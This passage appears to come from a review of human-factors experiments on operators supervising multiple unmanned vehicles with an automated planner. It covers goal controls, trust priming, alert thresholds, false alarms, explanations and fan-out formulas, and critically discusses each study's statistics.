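Clare and colleagues tested this kind of control with 30 people, nearly all students, who each completed two 20-minute missions. Ten people used a fixed objective function. Another ten had checkboxes to select any combination of five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The last ten had radio buttons, which allowed only one goal at a time. The weights were those in the example, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless the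 operator selected it.

The choice of goal strongly affected the vehicles' behaviour. If an operator selected only area coverage, the vehicles did not carry out the operator's search tasks and stopped actively tracking known targets. Operators with radio buttons could select only one goal at a time, so they had to keep switching if they wanted to both search and track.

Throughout one mission, operators had to track every target they found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, the command centre changed the instructions every five minutes. Operators first had to cover as much of the map as possible without destroying anything, then search two quarters of it, then track targets closely, and finally destroy all the hostile ones.

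These are the averages over both missions:

| Measure | Fixed | Radio buttons | Checkboxes | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 60% | 62% | 64% | No |
| Targets found | 81% | 89% | 87% | No |
| Time that targets were tracked | 89% | 85% | 90% | No |
| Utilization | 43% | 44% | 40% | No |
| Questions answered correctly | 75% | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 43% | 70% | 78% | Yes |
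| Self-rated performance (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Self-rated confidence (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | Yes |

Giving operators control over the planner's goals did not measurably improve overall mission results. With only ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it gives no good reason to expect a large one.

Radio buttons did help with one narrow task. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing instructions, when finding targets was the priority, operators with radio buttons found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.8 for the fixed function and 5.9 for the checkboxes. But three of the ten operators with radio buttons destroyed a hostile target while this was forbidden, and nobody in the other groups did. Even if the controls made no difference, there would be about a 9% chance that all three operators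 were in the same group. The controls may well have contributed, though, because operators with radio buttons changed the goals an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those with checkboxes, and each change was another opportunity for a mistake.

### Whether control improved awareness and workload

The researchers measured situation awareness by how accurately operators answered the command centre's questions and relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. Clare suggests that choosing goals encouraged operators to notice changes and helped them foresee what the vehicles would do under a given plan.

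The spread of the scores implies that each mission had only two questions, so the checkbox group answered 38 of 40 correctly and the fixed group 30 of 40. The relabelling results are more convincing because the gap was large in both missions.

A flaw in the interface also put the fixed group at a disadvantage. When the instructions forbade attacks, these operators could not stop the planner from scheduling them, and could refuse one only with a button that changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten used it at least once, and many did not change the label back when attacks became legal. The researchers therefore left this group out when comparing the number of hostile targets destroyed in that mission. The flaw can't explain the whole difference in relabelling, because the fixed group also did worse in the mission where attacks were always allowed (40% correct, compared with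 65% for the checkbox group).

Utilization, time spent in the Schedule Comparison Tool and self-rated workload did not differ significantly between the groups. But when the command centre asked a question about four minutes into the mission with changing instructions, the fixed group took an average of 22 seconds to answer, while the other groups each took 9. Clare reads the slower answers as a sign of less spare mental capacity. But attacks were still forbidden at that point, so some operators in the fixed group may have been busy refusing them. Near the end of the mission, when attacks were allowed, the checkbox group was still faster than the fixed group (6 seconds compared with 12). Reaction times to the other prompts did not differ significantly.

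Clare counts about 36 statistical tests in the experiment, enough to produce about two false positives even if nothing had an effect. The high self-ratings with checkboxes would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for this, but the findings on situation awareness would not. Some tests also treated each person's two missions as independent, the same problem as in the earlier experiments.

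### Why operators liked the control anyway

The best-supported benefit of the checkboxes is therefore that people felt more confident and thought they had done better. They were not significantly more or less satisfied with the planner's plans than the other groups. One person with checkboxes wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." More than half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves, which none of the controls allowed.

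Confidence without better results could be a problem if it makes operators less careful. But the measurements may also have missed something the operators valued. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft before the flights began. The instructions emphasized the value of the targets and the time needed. People made the best plans by those two criteria when they could not change the objective function, but they preferred the version that gave them the most control. They had also considered risk and distance, so their plans may have been better by their own standards.

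Clear instructions may provide some of the intended benefits of adjustable goals. Operators found 11% more targets when the instructions changed every five minutes. The fixed group improved the most, from 72% to 90% of the targets, even though they could not pass the new priorities on to the planner. Frequent reminders may have helped them decide where to create search tasks. However, the targets were in different places in the two missions, so one mission may have been easier.

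### High performers were less satisfied with the planner

Clare compared these 60 missions by area covered. Operators in the best 11 intervened more often and reviewed plans faster than those in the worst 26. They were also less satisfied with the planner's plans (p = 0.007). Across all 60 missions, less satisfied operators tended to create more search tasks.

The high performers were less satisfied with the planner, although a successful mission might be expected to leave them more satisfied. Clare uses satisfaction as a stand-in for trust, meaning the operator's belief that the planner will help achieve their goals. He thinks the high performers recognized early that the planner was poor at searching and made up for it. This is plausible because the planner's search method looks only a few waypoints ahead.

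Operators gave the ratings after the mission, however, so their dissatisfaction could be a result of intervening rather than a cause of it. For example, an operator who creates many search tasks will more often see the planner leave one out. The best 11 missions could also have come from only six people, because each person completed two.

The high performers reviewed plans quickly and put their effort into guiding the search, although distrustful operators are usually thought to spend a long time checking every plan. The high performers' doubts may have been useful because they concerned the planner's main weakness, whereas general suspicion might only have led to longer reviews.

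### Priming operators to trust or doubt the planner

Researchers have to change trust to find out whether it affects performance. Clare did this with 48 people, who each completed two 20-minute missions, using a method psychologists call priming. After the training, a third of them read six favourable comments about the planner from previous participants, a third read six complaints, and a third read nothing. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, by Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), is the journal article on the experiment.

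Clare expected the complaints to help because an operator with less trust in the planner should intervene more, and so cover more of the map. Most people can improve on this planner's searching. In 80 of the 96 missions, the vehicles covered more than the 56% of the area they covered for an operator who accepted every plan.

During the missions, people primed by reading praise rated their trust 15% higher than those who had read nothing. Reading complaints did not significantly lower trust. On a longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the three groups.

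The three groups covered almost the same amount of area (p = 0.984). They also did not differ significantly in the number of targets found or in how long targets were tracked.

The complaints may have done some harm. In 14 missions, an operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked when the instructions forbade it. People who had read complaints accounted for 11 of these, when about five would be expected if priming made no difference. They also took longer to answer two of the command centre's questions, so Clare suggests that they had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood an instruction. Covering slightly more of the map does not make up for attacking a friendly vehicle.

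People who have just read praise for a planner may give it a high trust rating because they think the researchers expect one. Behaviour can serve as a check on these ratings. In the experiment in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people guided several aircraft past enemy fire while an artificial agent recommended routes. The researchers inferred trust from whether people accepted, rejected or ignored the recommendations. OPS-USERS could provide a similar measure, such as how often operators change a proposed plan before accepting it.

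### Trust and frustration during the mission

Operators in the priming experiment rated their trust every two minutes, which shows how it changed during a mission. In the 17 missions that covered the most area, trust started fairly low and stayed there. In the 15 that covered the least, it started higher and fell. The two groups differed significantly in how trust changed over time (p = 0.006), but not in its average level. This fits Clare's idea that successful operators recognize the planner's limits early, though trust could also have fallen because the mission was going badly.

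Clare also tested whether a demanding standard would make operators work harder. A graph on the screen compared the area they had covered with a reference line, which they were told in training was the average performance of previous users. Half of the participants saw a line based on poor earlier missions, ending at 53% of the map, and half saw one based on the best earlier missions, ending at 77%.

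The high line did not increase the area covered. It mainly discouraged people, whose confidence ratings were 30% lower than those of the low-line group. In written comments, 79% of the high-line group mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the low-line group. Some blamed the planner, although it was the same for everyone. Complaints are therefore an uncertain guide to a planner's quality, because they also depend on what operators expect to achieve.

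### A benefit found only among gamers

The best-known result of the priming experiment comes from the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least once a week, whom Clare classified as gamers. The five gamers who had read complaints covered 66.0% of the area on average, compared with 59.6% for the six who had read praise, a relative improvement of about 10%. The abstract of Clare's thesis presents the 10% figure as an improvement in system performance, but does not mention that priming made no difference to the area covered by participants as a whole.

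Some evidence suggests the effect is real. Gamers who had read complaints replanned more often and created more search tasks than those who had read praise, much like the high performers in the earlier experiment. A computer model had also predicted that lower trust would improve performance by about this much. But the prediction was for operators in general, and it was wrong for them. It matched the data only after Clare analyzed the gamers separately.

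The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), even though the test treated the 22 missions of 11 people as independent. When Clare looked only at gamers who had seen the low reference line, the p-value fell to 0.046, but that comparison included only eight people. He also examined other traits, including television viewing and military experience, and dividing a small sample in more ways makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

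If priming had no effect on the average participant but complaints helped gamers, they must also have hurt non-gamers. If each priming group covered 63% of the area on average, the same as the whole experiment, non-gamers covered about 62% after reading complaints and about 65% after reading praise. Clare found no significant effect among non-gamers, and there is no obvious reason why complaints would harm them. The opposite differences in the two subgroups are at least as likely to be due to chance.

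The gamer result is best treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment. If the true difference were as large as the one Clare found, researchers would need about 30 gamers in each group, each completing one mission, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would probably need more, because effects that stand out in small samples tend to shrink in repeat experiments. A specific warning, such as that the planner tends to neglect distant parts of the map, would also be worth testing in place of the general complaints. Operators would then know when to doubt the planner, and might avoid the mistaken attacks.

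### Why gaming experience might help or harm

The OPS-USERS experiments disagree about whether gamers make better operators:

| Experiment | Length of mission | Findings on gaming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alert intervals | 10 minutes | The consenters, who performed best, played more than average |
| Adjustable goals | 20 minutes | Gaming did not predict performance or utilization |
| Trust priming | 20 minutes | Gaming was unrelated to area covered, but went with better tracking, lower utilization and higher trust |
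| Low workload | 4 hours | Gaming went with worse performance at destroying hostile targets |

The priming experiment offers a possible explanation. Gamers spent less time on each replan and were busy for less of the mission. They also trusted the planner more and seemed to create fewer search tasks, though this last difference was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Working faster gives an operator more time to improve on the planner, but an operator who trusts it too much may not use that time.

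Speed should matter most in short missions with frequent alerts, where slow operators fall behind. This could be why gaming experience was associated with good results in the fixed-interval experiment of Cummings and colleagues. When operators have more time, the decision to intervene matters more, and high trust could cancel out the advantage of speed. Fewer search tasks would also leave the vehicles more time for tracking, which is consistent with the gamers' better tracking results. In a four-hour mission, being quick with a mouse helps little, and people used to fast games may find the waiting especially hard.

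This explanation is speculative. The correlations in the priming experiment were mostly weak, and the studies relied on participants' own reports of how often they played games. Gamers may also differ from other people in age, sex or field of study. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring each person's speed and trust before the mission, then varying the number of alerts. If it is right, speed should predict good results when alerts are frequent, high trust should predict poor searching when alerts are rare, and gaming experience should add little to these predictions once speed and trust are known.

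## Experiments on alert thresholds, false alarms and explanations

Operators also learn from past alerts whether the planner's suggestions are worth reviewing. An operator who has found nothing useful in three plans in a row may ignore the next alert, even if that plan matters. How often this happens depends partly on the improvement threshold, which was 10% in one version of OPS-USERS and 5% in another. The experiments described so far did not compare thresholds on the same mission, so the evidence comes from other systems, most of which warn people about faults or hazards instead of proposing plans.

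### The threshold as a choice between errors

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine picks out the events that matter when the evidence is uncertain. For replan alerts, the evidence is how much better a new plan scores, and the events that matter are plans worth the operator's time. Each candidate plan has one of four outcomes:

| | Plan worth reviewing | Plan not worth reviewing |
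|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct rejection |

The improvement threshold is the criterion, meaning the amount of evidence that triggers an alert. The base rate is the share of candidate plans that are worth reviewing. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are worth reviewing, and that a designer can choose between two thresholds. The numbers are made up:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
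|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Useful alerts | 18 | 12 |
| Useless alerts | 16 | 4 |
| All alerts | 34 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that are useful | 53% | 75% |
| Worthwhile plans missed | 2 | 8 |

The strict threshold more than halves the number of alerts, but the operator gets no alert for eight worthwhile plans. If each review takes 12 seconds, the operator spends another 216 seconds on reviews with the loose threshold and gets six more useful plans, which is 36 seconds for each extra plan. That time is well spent if the plan sends an aircraft after a hostile target that is about to escape, but not if it only shortens a search route a little.

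The theory also gives a rule for choosing the criterion. The planner should send an alert when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a given improvement in score is for a worthwhile plan than for a worthless one. With a base rate of 20%, the first term is 4. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1, so the planner should send an alert whenever the improvement is more likely for a worthwhile plan than for a worthless one.

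If only five of the 100 candidates were worthwhile, the right-hand side would rise to almost 5, so the threshold should be much stricter. With the looser threshold, the operator would receive four or five useful alerts and 19 useless ones. A threshold that works well while targets are appearing may therefore produce mostly useless alerts when little is happening.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. How well the score separates good plans from bad ones is a different quantity, called sensitivity:

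sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The loose threshold gives 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.1, and the strict one gives 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.9, so the planner is about equally good at distinguishing worthwhile plans from useless ones at both thresholds. If its sensitivity were 3, it could find 18 of the 20 worthwhile plans with three or four useless alerts instead of 16. To achieve that, designers would need an objective function closer to what the operator wants.

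The theory treats each candidate plan as a separate event, so it often overstates the harm of a miss in replanning. With a 10% threshold, the operator gets no alert for a plan that scores 8% better by adding one new target. A minute later, a second target may raise the improvement to 12%, and the alert then covers both. Many misses therefore only delay the improvement, unless the opportunity is too brief to last until the next alert.

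### Compliance and reliance

The review by Chen and colleagues quotes definitions of two ways people respond to an alerting system. Compliance is the tendency to agree with the system when it gives an alert. Reliance is the assumption that everything is normal while the system is silent, which frees a person to do something else.

In OPS-USERS, an operator complies by opening the Schedule Comparison Tool after an alert, and relies on the planner by leaving the tool closed between alerts. A consenter who replans early when alerts come every 120 seconds has high compliance but limited reliance. A dissenter who replans every 20 seconds regardless of the alerts shows little compliance or reliance. Complying with a fault alarm differs in that it usually means accepting that there is a fault, whereas an operator who opens the tool may still reject the plan.

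One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. An operator with low compliance answers alerts late or not at all, while one with low reliance keeps checking things the aid should be checking, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

### Experiments with false alarms and misses

Dixon and Wickens tested these expectations in two experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. False alarms affected compliance, misses affected reliance, and the two effects were largely independent.

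Wickens, Dixon and colleagues varied the alert threshold in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Participants flew a mission and surveyed the ground under a high workload. One group had no aid to monitor the aircraft's systems, another had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. Of these two imperfect aids, one had a low threshold that led to false alarms and the other had a high threshold that led to misses. The researchers also tracked where participants looked.

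Frequent false alarms made participants worse at handling the system failures that the aid was there to detect. Frequent misses did more harm to their other work, because they spent more time looking at the system displays. Misses could also be a problem if designers raise the threshold to reduce the number of replan alerts. Operators who come to believe that the alerts miss good plans may open the tool on their own, in which case the higher threshold will save them little time.

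Later results suggest that false alarms do more harm than misses. A 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues, described in the same review, found that they hurt performance more on the automated task and at least as much on the other task. They also reduced both compliance and reliance. The researchers attributed this to people losing trust in the system as a whole.

This loss of compliance could cancel the benefit of the loose threshold. If operators responded to 90% of the alerts from the strict threshold but only 60% of those from the loose one, they would review about 11 worthwhile plans in both cases (12 × 0.9 and 18 × 0.6), but the loose threshold would interrupt them twice as often. The figure of 36 seconds per additional plan is based on operators answering every alert, which most participants in the fixed-interval experiment did not do.

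Wickens and Dixon reviewed many experiments and estimated that an unreliable aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. This figure should not be applied directly to replan alerts. Counting hits and correct rejections, the loose threshold in the example is right 82% of the time and the strict one 88%, so both exceed 70%. But a planner that never sent an alert would be right 80% of the time, since 80 of the 100 plans are not worth reviewing. When worthwhile plans are rare, the share of alerts that are useful is probably a better guide to how operators will respond.

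### Route changes for four robots

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, studied a system much closer to a replanner. Participants managed four ground robots in a simulated military mission with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates the robots and changes their routes as events unfold. RoboLeader's recommendations were 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The researchers also varied how cluttered the scene was by including or omitting friendly soldiers.

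The type of error affected detecting targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation, the tasks that required people to scan the display. Participants with better spatial ability did better at detecting targets and editing routes. Those with better attentional control (the ability to focus and shift attention at will) did better at multitasking, especially at the secondary tasks of communicating and watching gauges.

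The best threshold may also depend on the operator's attentional control. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, participants who rated their own attentional control as high suffered more from false alarms, because they stopped using the aid. Those who rated it as low suffered more from misses, because they trusted the aid too much and overlooked what it had missed. If this held for replan alerts, a strict threshold would suit operators with high attentional control, and a loose one would suit those with low attentional control.

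That is a reason to test adjustable thresholds, but not yet to assign them by questionnaire, because participants rated their own attentional control, and their confidence may have influenced both the rating and their use of the aid. The review cites work by Lee and Moray in which operators tended to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. Confidence could also explain some of the dissent in OPS-USERS, where the dissenters may have thought they knew better than the planner when to replan.

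### Accurate alerts that need no action

A fault alarm is false when it reports a fault that has not happened. Replan alerts are rarely false in this sense, because the planner has found a plan with a better score. But the operator may have no use for that plan, perhaps because the change is trivial or a more urgent task is waiting.

Lees and Lee (2007) separated these two cases. They used "unnecessary alarms" for legitimate alerts that call for no response in the circumstances. Such alerts increased people's trust and made them more likely to comply with later ones, the opposite of what false alarms usually do. One plausible reason is that people could see what had triggered the alert and learned that the system worked as they expected.

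Whether unneeded replan alerts have this benefit probably depends on how easily operators can see what prompted them. If a new target has just appeared and the proposed plan includes it, the operator can understand the alert even if they would rather wait. But an alert may look like a mistake if the plan rearranges several tasks for a 6% gain in a formula the operator never sees. This may explain some of the frustration with the planner in the first OPS-USERS experiment.

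Operators still need time to review unneeded replan alerts, even if these alerts build trust, so the finding by Lees and Lee does not justify a loose threshold when operators are busy. The finding does suggest that unneeded replan alerts are unlikely to make compliance collapse, as false fault alarms can, at least if operators can see the reason for each alert.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that people tend to abandon even a reliable aid if its few mistakes are conspicuous, such as failing to detect a target in plain view. The equivalent in OPS-USERS would be a plan that leaves out a high-priority target the operator has just labelled. The omission may be justified, for example by a lack of fuel, but an operator who does not know the reason will probably see it as an error.

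### Explicit warnings for novice supervisors

Operators can miss an accurate alert. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much explicit warnings help novices supervise several robots. Twenty-two people, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow set paths on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. Unless the participant sent it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped. In half the sessions, an orange icon beside the map marked each drifting robot, and in the other half participants had to spot the drift on the map.

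The analysis covers 21 people and excludes one who chose to watch without intervening. When participants supervised six robots, the median number that stopped was zero with warnings and two without. Participants also corrected drifting robots about two seconds sooner with warnings. When they supervised three robots, the warnings saved about one second and made no significant difference to the number that stopped. Participants found locating important information less exhausting with warnings.

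The overall benefit was much smaller than these results suggest. Participants earned ten points for each second that a robot stayed on its path, so a perfect session with six robots was worth 9,000 points. The warnings raised the average score by about 170 points, or 2% of the maximum. Two seconds matter little when a robot that drifts still earns half its points and the supervisor has no other task. The sessions also lasted only two and a half minutes, too short for anyone to get bored or tired of the icons.

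The warnings also led people to intervene before the robots could correct themselves. With six robots and no warnings, the robots typically corrected 18% of their drifts themselves, compared with none in the other three conditions. Intervening early made sense under the experiment's rules, because waiting lost points and risked a stop. On a mission where each intervention has a downside, the same warnings could cause unnecessary work.

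Bahodi and colleagues varied only the number of robots and how the system presented a problem. An orange icon always meant that a robot had left its path, which the participant could also have seen on the map. A replan alert signals that a better plan may exist, which operators can't see on the map, so it is probably harder to do without. But operators need much longer to judge a plan than to see that a robot is off course, so a quicker first response will improve the outcome less.

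### Systems that direct an operator's attention

A system can also decide which problem the operator should handle next. Chien, Lewis and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), which compared three ways of presenting robots' requests for help during simulated searches for disaster victims. An open queue showed all the requests at once, while the other two displays showed one at a time, either the oldest or the one that would take the least time to resolve. The quickest-first display was statistically indistinguishable from the best on every measure except missed victims. On that measure, the oldest-first display did better and the open queue did worse.

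In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) then examined what happens when the system fails to report some problems. Forty-eight people each supervised six robots for 15 minutes. Their main task was to mark victims on a map, and their secondary task was to steer robots out of trouble when a camera, control link or map display failed. Half had an open queue, and the other half had a display that showed only the quickest repair and moved on once they completed it. Within each half, the system reported either 90% or 50% of the failures.

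When the system reported more failures, participants resolved more of them. The robots then covered more ground and passed more victims, but participants marked a smaller share of the victims that appeared on camera. Chien and colleagues suggest that the steady alarms kept people busy repairing robots instead of watching the video. Because the robots passed more victims, participants may not have found fewer overall, so the result is stronger evidence of divided attention than of worse mission performance.

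The loss occurred mainly with the open queue. With one alarm at a time, performance was about the same whether the system reported 90% or 50% of failures. When reporting was good, workload ratings were highest with the open queue and lowest with the single-alarm display. Most of these comparisons narrowly missed or barely met the usual standard of statistical significance, and each group had only 12 people if the groups were equal. The results are consistent with the idea that a visible list of unsolved problems draws people away from a more important task that has no alarm.

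Participants' clicks are a direct sign of how much they relied on the alarms. When the open queue omitted half of the failures, people selected robots through the camera pictures more often, as expected if misses lead people to check for themselves. With the single-alarm display, they mostly used the cameras regardless of how many failures it reported. Which alarm the system showed next seems to have mattered little to them, even though they had to resolve one alarm before they could see another.

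Other work by this group and its colleagues helps to explain why good guidance can go unused. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues report that guiding people towards a demonstrably better way of choosing robots did not improve performance. They had suspected that people switch tasks less easily when someone else decides when to switch. Crandall (2011) argues that a system that computes where attention should go ought to guide operators without dictating to them, because small changes in the environment can make a model's predictions badly wrong.

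Replan alerts already leave the operator free to finish a chat message or label a target first, and this work supports keeping that freedom. It also suggests that operators may review plans instead of creating search tasks, because the replan button flashes and neglected areas of the map do not. Creating search tasks probably did more for mission results, and the alert interval alone does not reveal this drawback.

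### Warnings that operators can feel

Operators already have to watch the map, the sensor images and the flashing button, so a vibration might alert them without hiding anything on the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, a Cranfield University study, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, one at a time, as up to three other vehicles converged on it. They used screens, the vest or both. The position of each vibration on the vest showed the hazard's direction and, for the drone, its height.

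After each trial participants rated their own situation awareness. The score adds their ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they could give it, then subtracts how demanding it was:

| Average score | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Scores were significantly higher with the vest, with or without screens. Monitoring the drone led to lower awareness and a higher workload than monitoring the car, plausibly because hazards could come from 14 positions instead of eight, and from above or below. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, but the researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the vest does not add to workload.

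The awareness scores are also open to doubt. Participants rated their own understanding of the situation, and someone who cannot see the scene is unlikely to notice what they missed. The task may also have felt simpler with the screens off because there was less to take in. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards aloud, and the accuracy of those reports would be a better test of awareness than the ratings.

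A sound announced the hazards in every condition, so the experiment tested how well the vest told people where to look, not whether a vibration attracts attention better than a sound or a flash. For a replan alert, a vibration on one side of the body could point to the vehicle or area that a new plan affects, but the operator would still have to look at the screen to judge the plan. Wang and colleagues also set no time limit and gave people only one vehicle to watch, while an operator of several vehicles would have to learn which of many events each vibration stood for.

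### Showing why the planner chose a plan

Operators still have to judge the proposed plan, even when an alert is well timed. In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell with four simulated aircraft, described in the review by Chen and colleagues, operators who frequently had to replan did worst with automation that worked roughly by consent. They could not combine information from different sources, weigh the uncertainties and set priorities in time. Olson and Sarter found that airline pilots under time pressure often failed to notice conflicts before approving an automated action, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

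An explanation might help operators find a plan's weak points quickly, but it might also make a bad plan more convincing. This could lead to complacency, which in this research means accepting the automation's suggestions without checking them properly.

Wright, Chen and colleagues studied this with a later version of RoboLeader in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and the agent sometimes suggested another route. Some suggestions were wrong, so the researchers could count how often people accepted a bad one. Groups differed in how much of the agent's reasoning they could see.

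In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but further information that created ambiguity made them more complacent, and their performance fell. In the second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the proposed one. Access to the reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

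As in the second experiment, the Schedule Comparison Tool shows the current plan and the proposal side by side, so explanations might add less to OPS-USERS than to a system that shows only the proposal. However, the tool does not show what the planner failed to consider. A short statement such as "the search of the bay was dropped for lack of fuel" would give the operator new information that is easy to check.

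### Explanations for several drones at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) examined how much detail people can absorb. They recorded simulated searches in which four drones changed their behaviour without human approval, for example by flying lower in mist or following a person, and the screen showed the reasons. In a preliminary exercise with 26 students, 83% could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events.

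The researchers then shortened the text and showed a full explanation only when the software's confidence in its decision was low. They tested the new design with 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos of about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. Two of the videos had two events at once, one of which the software had misjudged. Among the online workers, 64% of those given minimal explanations were aware of both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones.

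The difference is plausible but uncertain. Even if all 78 workers had watched one of these two videos, a gap of 16 percentage points would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and the real groups were smaller. The videos differed as well as the explanations. The workers' most common complaint, that things happened too fast, supports the result.

People also tended to believe drones that were wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and followed it. Workers answered 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video where a drone responded correctly to mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted that there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made this bias worse, but they needed a group that saw the same mistake without an explanation to show this, and every video included some form of explanation.

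Showing details only when confidence is low adds another threshold, which can also produce errors. It saves the operator's attention if the confidence score accurately reflects how likely the software is to be wrong. But when the software is confident and wrong, the operator gets the shortest explanation when they most need something to check. A safer rule for a planner might be to give details whenever a plan drops a high-priority task or makes a large change, regardless of its confidence score.

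The order in which people see information may matter as much as the amount. In target recognition experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who made their own decision before seeing the computer's tended to stick with it even when it was worse. When the computer's answer appeared together with the scene, they tended to rely on it too much. The working plan in OPS-USERS starts out as a copy of the planner's proposal, so the design probably makes operators more likely to accept it. Asking operators to decide first what they want changed could counteract this, but reviews would take longer and operators might stick with their own choices even when the planner's were better.

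### How closely the experiments resemble replanning

The experiments changed different things, and only some of them concerned plans:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Subject of the alert or suggestion | Relevance to replan alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Threshold, and whether the aid was perfect, imperfect or absent | Faults in one aircraft | Direct for the choice between errors, indirect for plans |
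| Dixon and Wickens | Reliability: false alarms and misses | Faults in one aircraft | Shows how each error may change behaviour |
| Chen and colleagues | Reliability: amount and type of error | Route changes for four robots | Closest match |
| Chien and colleagues | Reliability (misses) and presentation | Failures of six robots | Good for competition between tasks |
| Bahodi and colleagues | Presentation and number of robots | Robots leaving their paths | Limited to noticing an alert |
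| Wang and colleagues | Presentation and type of vehicle | Hazards around one vehicle | Limited to locating an event |
| Wright and colleagues | Presentation: reasoning and route information | Route changes for a convoy | Close for judging a plan |
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Presentation and whether the drones were right | Actions that drones had already taken | Moderate, since participants approved nothing |

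The fault-alarm results are hard to apply to replan alerts, mainly because operators get much poorer feedback about plans than about faults. Someone who checks a gauge after an alarm soon knows whether there is a fault. An operator who accepts or rejects a proposed plan never sees how the alternative would have turned out. Operators will therefore judge replan alerts by what they can see, such as whether the proposal looks different from the current plan or contains an obvious flaw. Their compliance could fall even though the plans are good, or stay high even though the reviews achieve nothing.

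Misses are even harder to notice, because no alarm or breakdown reveals a plan that the planner never offered. In the fault experiments, people learned from failures that the aid was unreliable and began to check for themselves. In OPS-USERS, the graph of current and proposed scores is a partial substitute for such failures, since it can show a better plan that falls below the alert threshold. But the planner calculates those scores, so a plan that its formula wrongly ranks as poor will not stand out on the graph either. Changing the threshold neither causes nor fixes misses that come from the formula, so operators need some reason to replan besides the alerts, such as a message from the command centre or a part of the map that nobody has searched.

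## Mathematical and computer models of the operator

An experiment can test only a few alert intervals and numbers of vehicles. A designer who wants to know whether one person could supervise six vehicles instead of four, or answer alerts every 60 seconds, must run another experiment or use a model of the operator. The simplest models use only two numbers, while the most elaborate one for OPS-USERS includes trust, expectations and overload.

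### How many vehicles one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots or vehicles that one person can control effectively. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested several ways of predicting it, including a formula by Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the vehicle's situation, decide what it should do and enter the command. Suppose a vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds. While one vehicle works alone, the operator has time to serve four others, so the fan-out is five.

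The operator also needs time to decide which vehicle to serve next, known as switching time. Meanwhile, a vehicle that needs help may be waiting. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the operator takes five seconds to choose each vehicle, and each vehicle waits five seconds as a result, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. A round of four vehicles then takes 80 seconds, in which each vehicle works well for 60 seconds, waits for five and gets attention for 15. If no vehicle may wait, the operator can manage only three.

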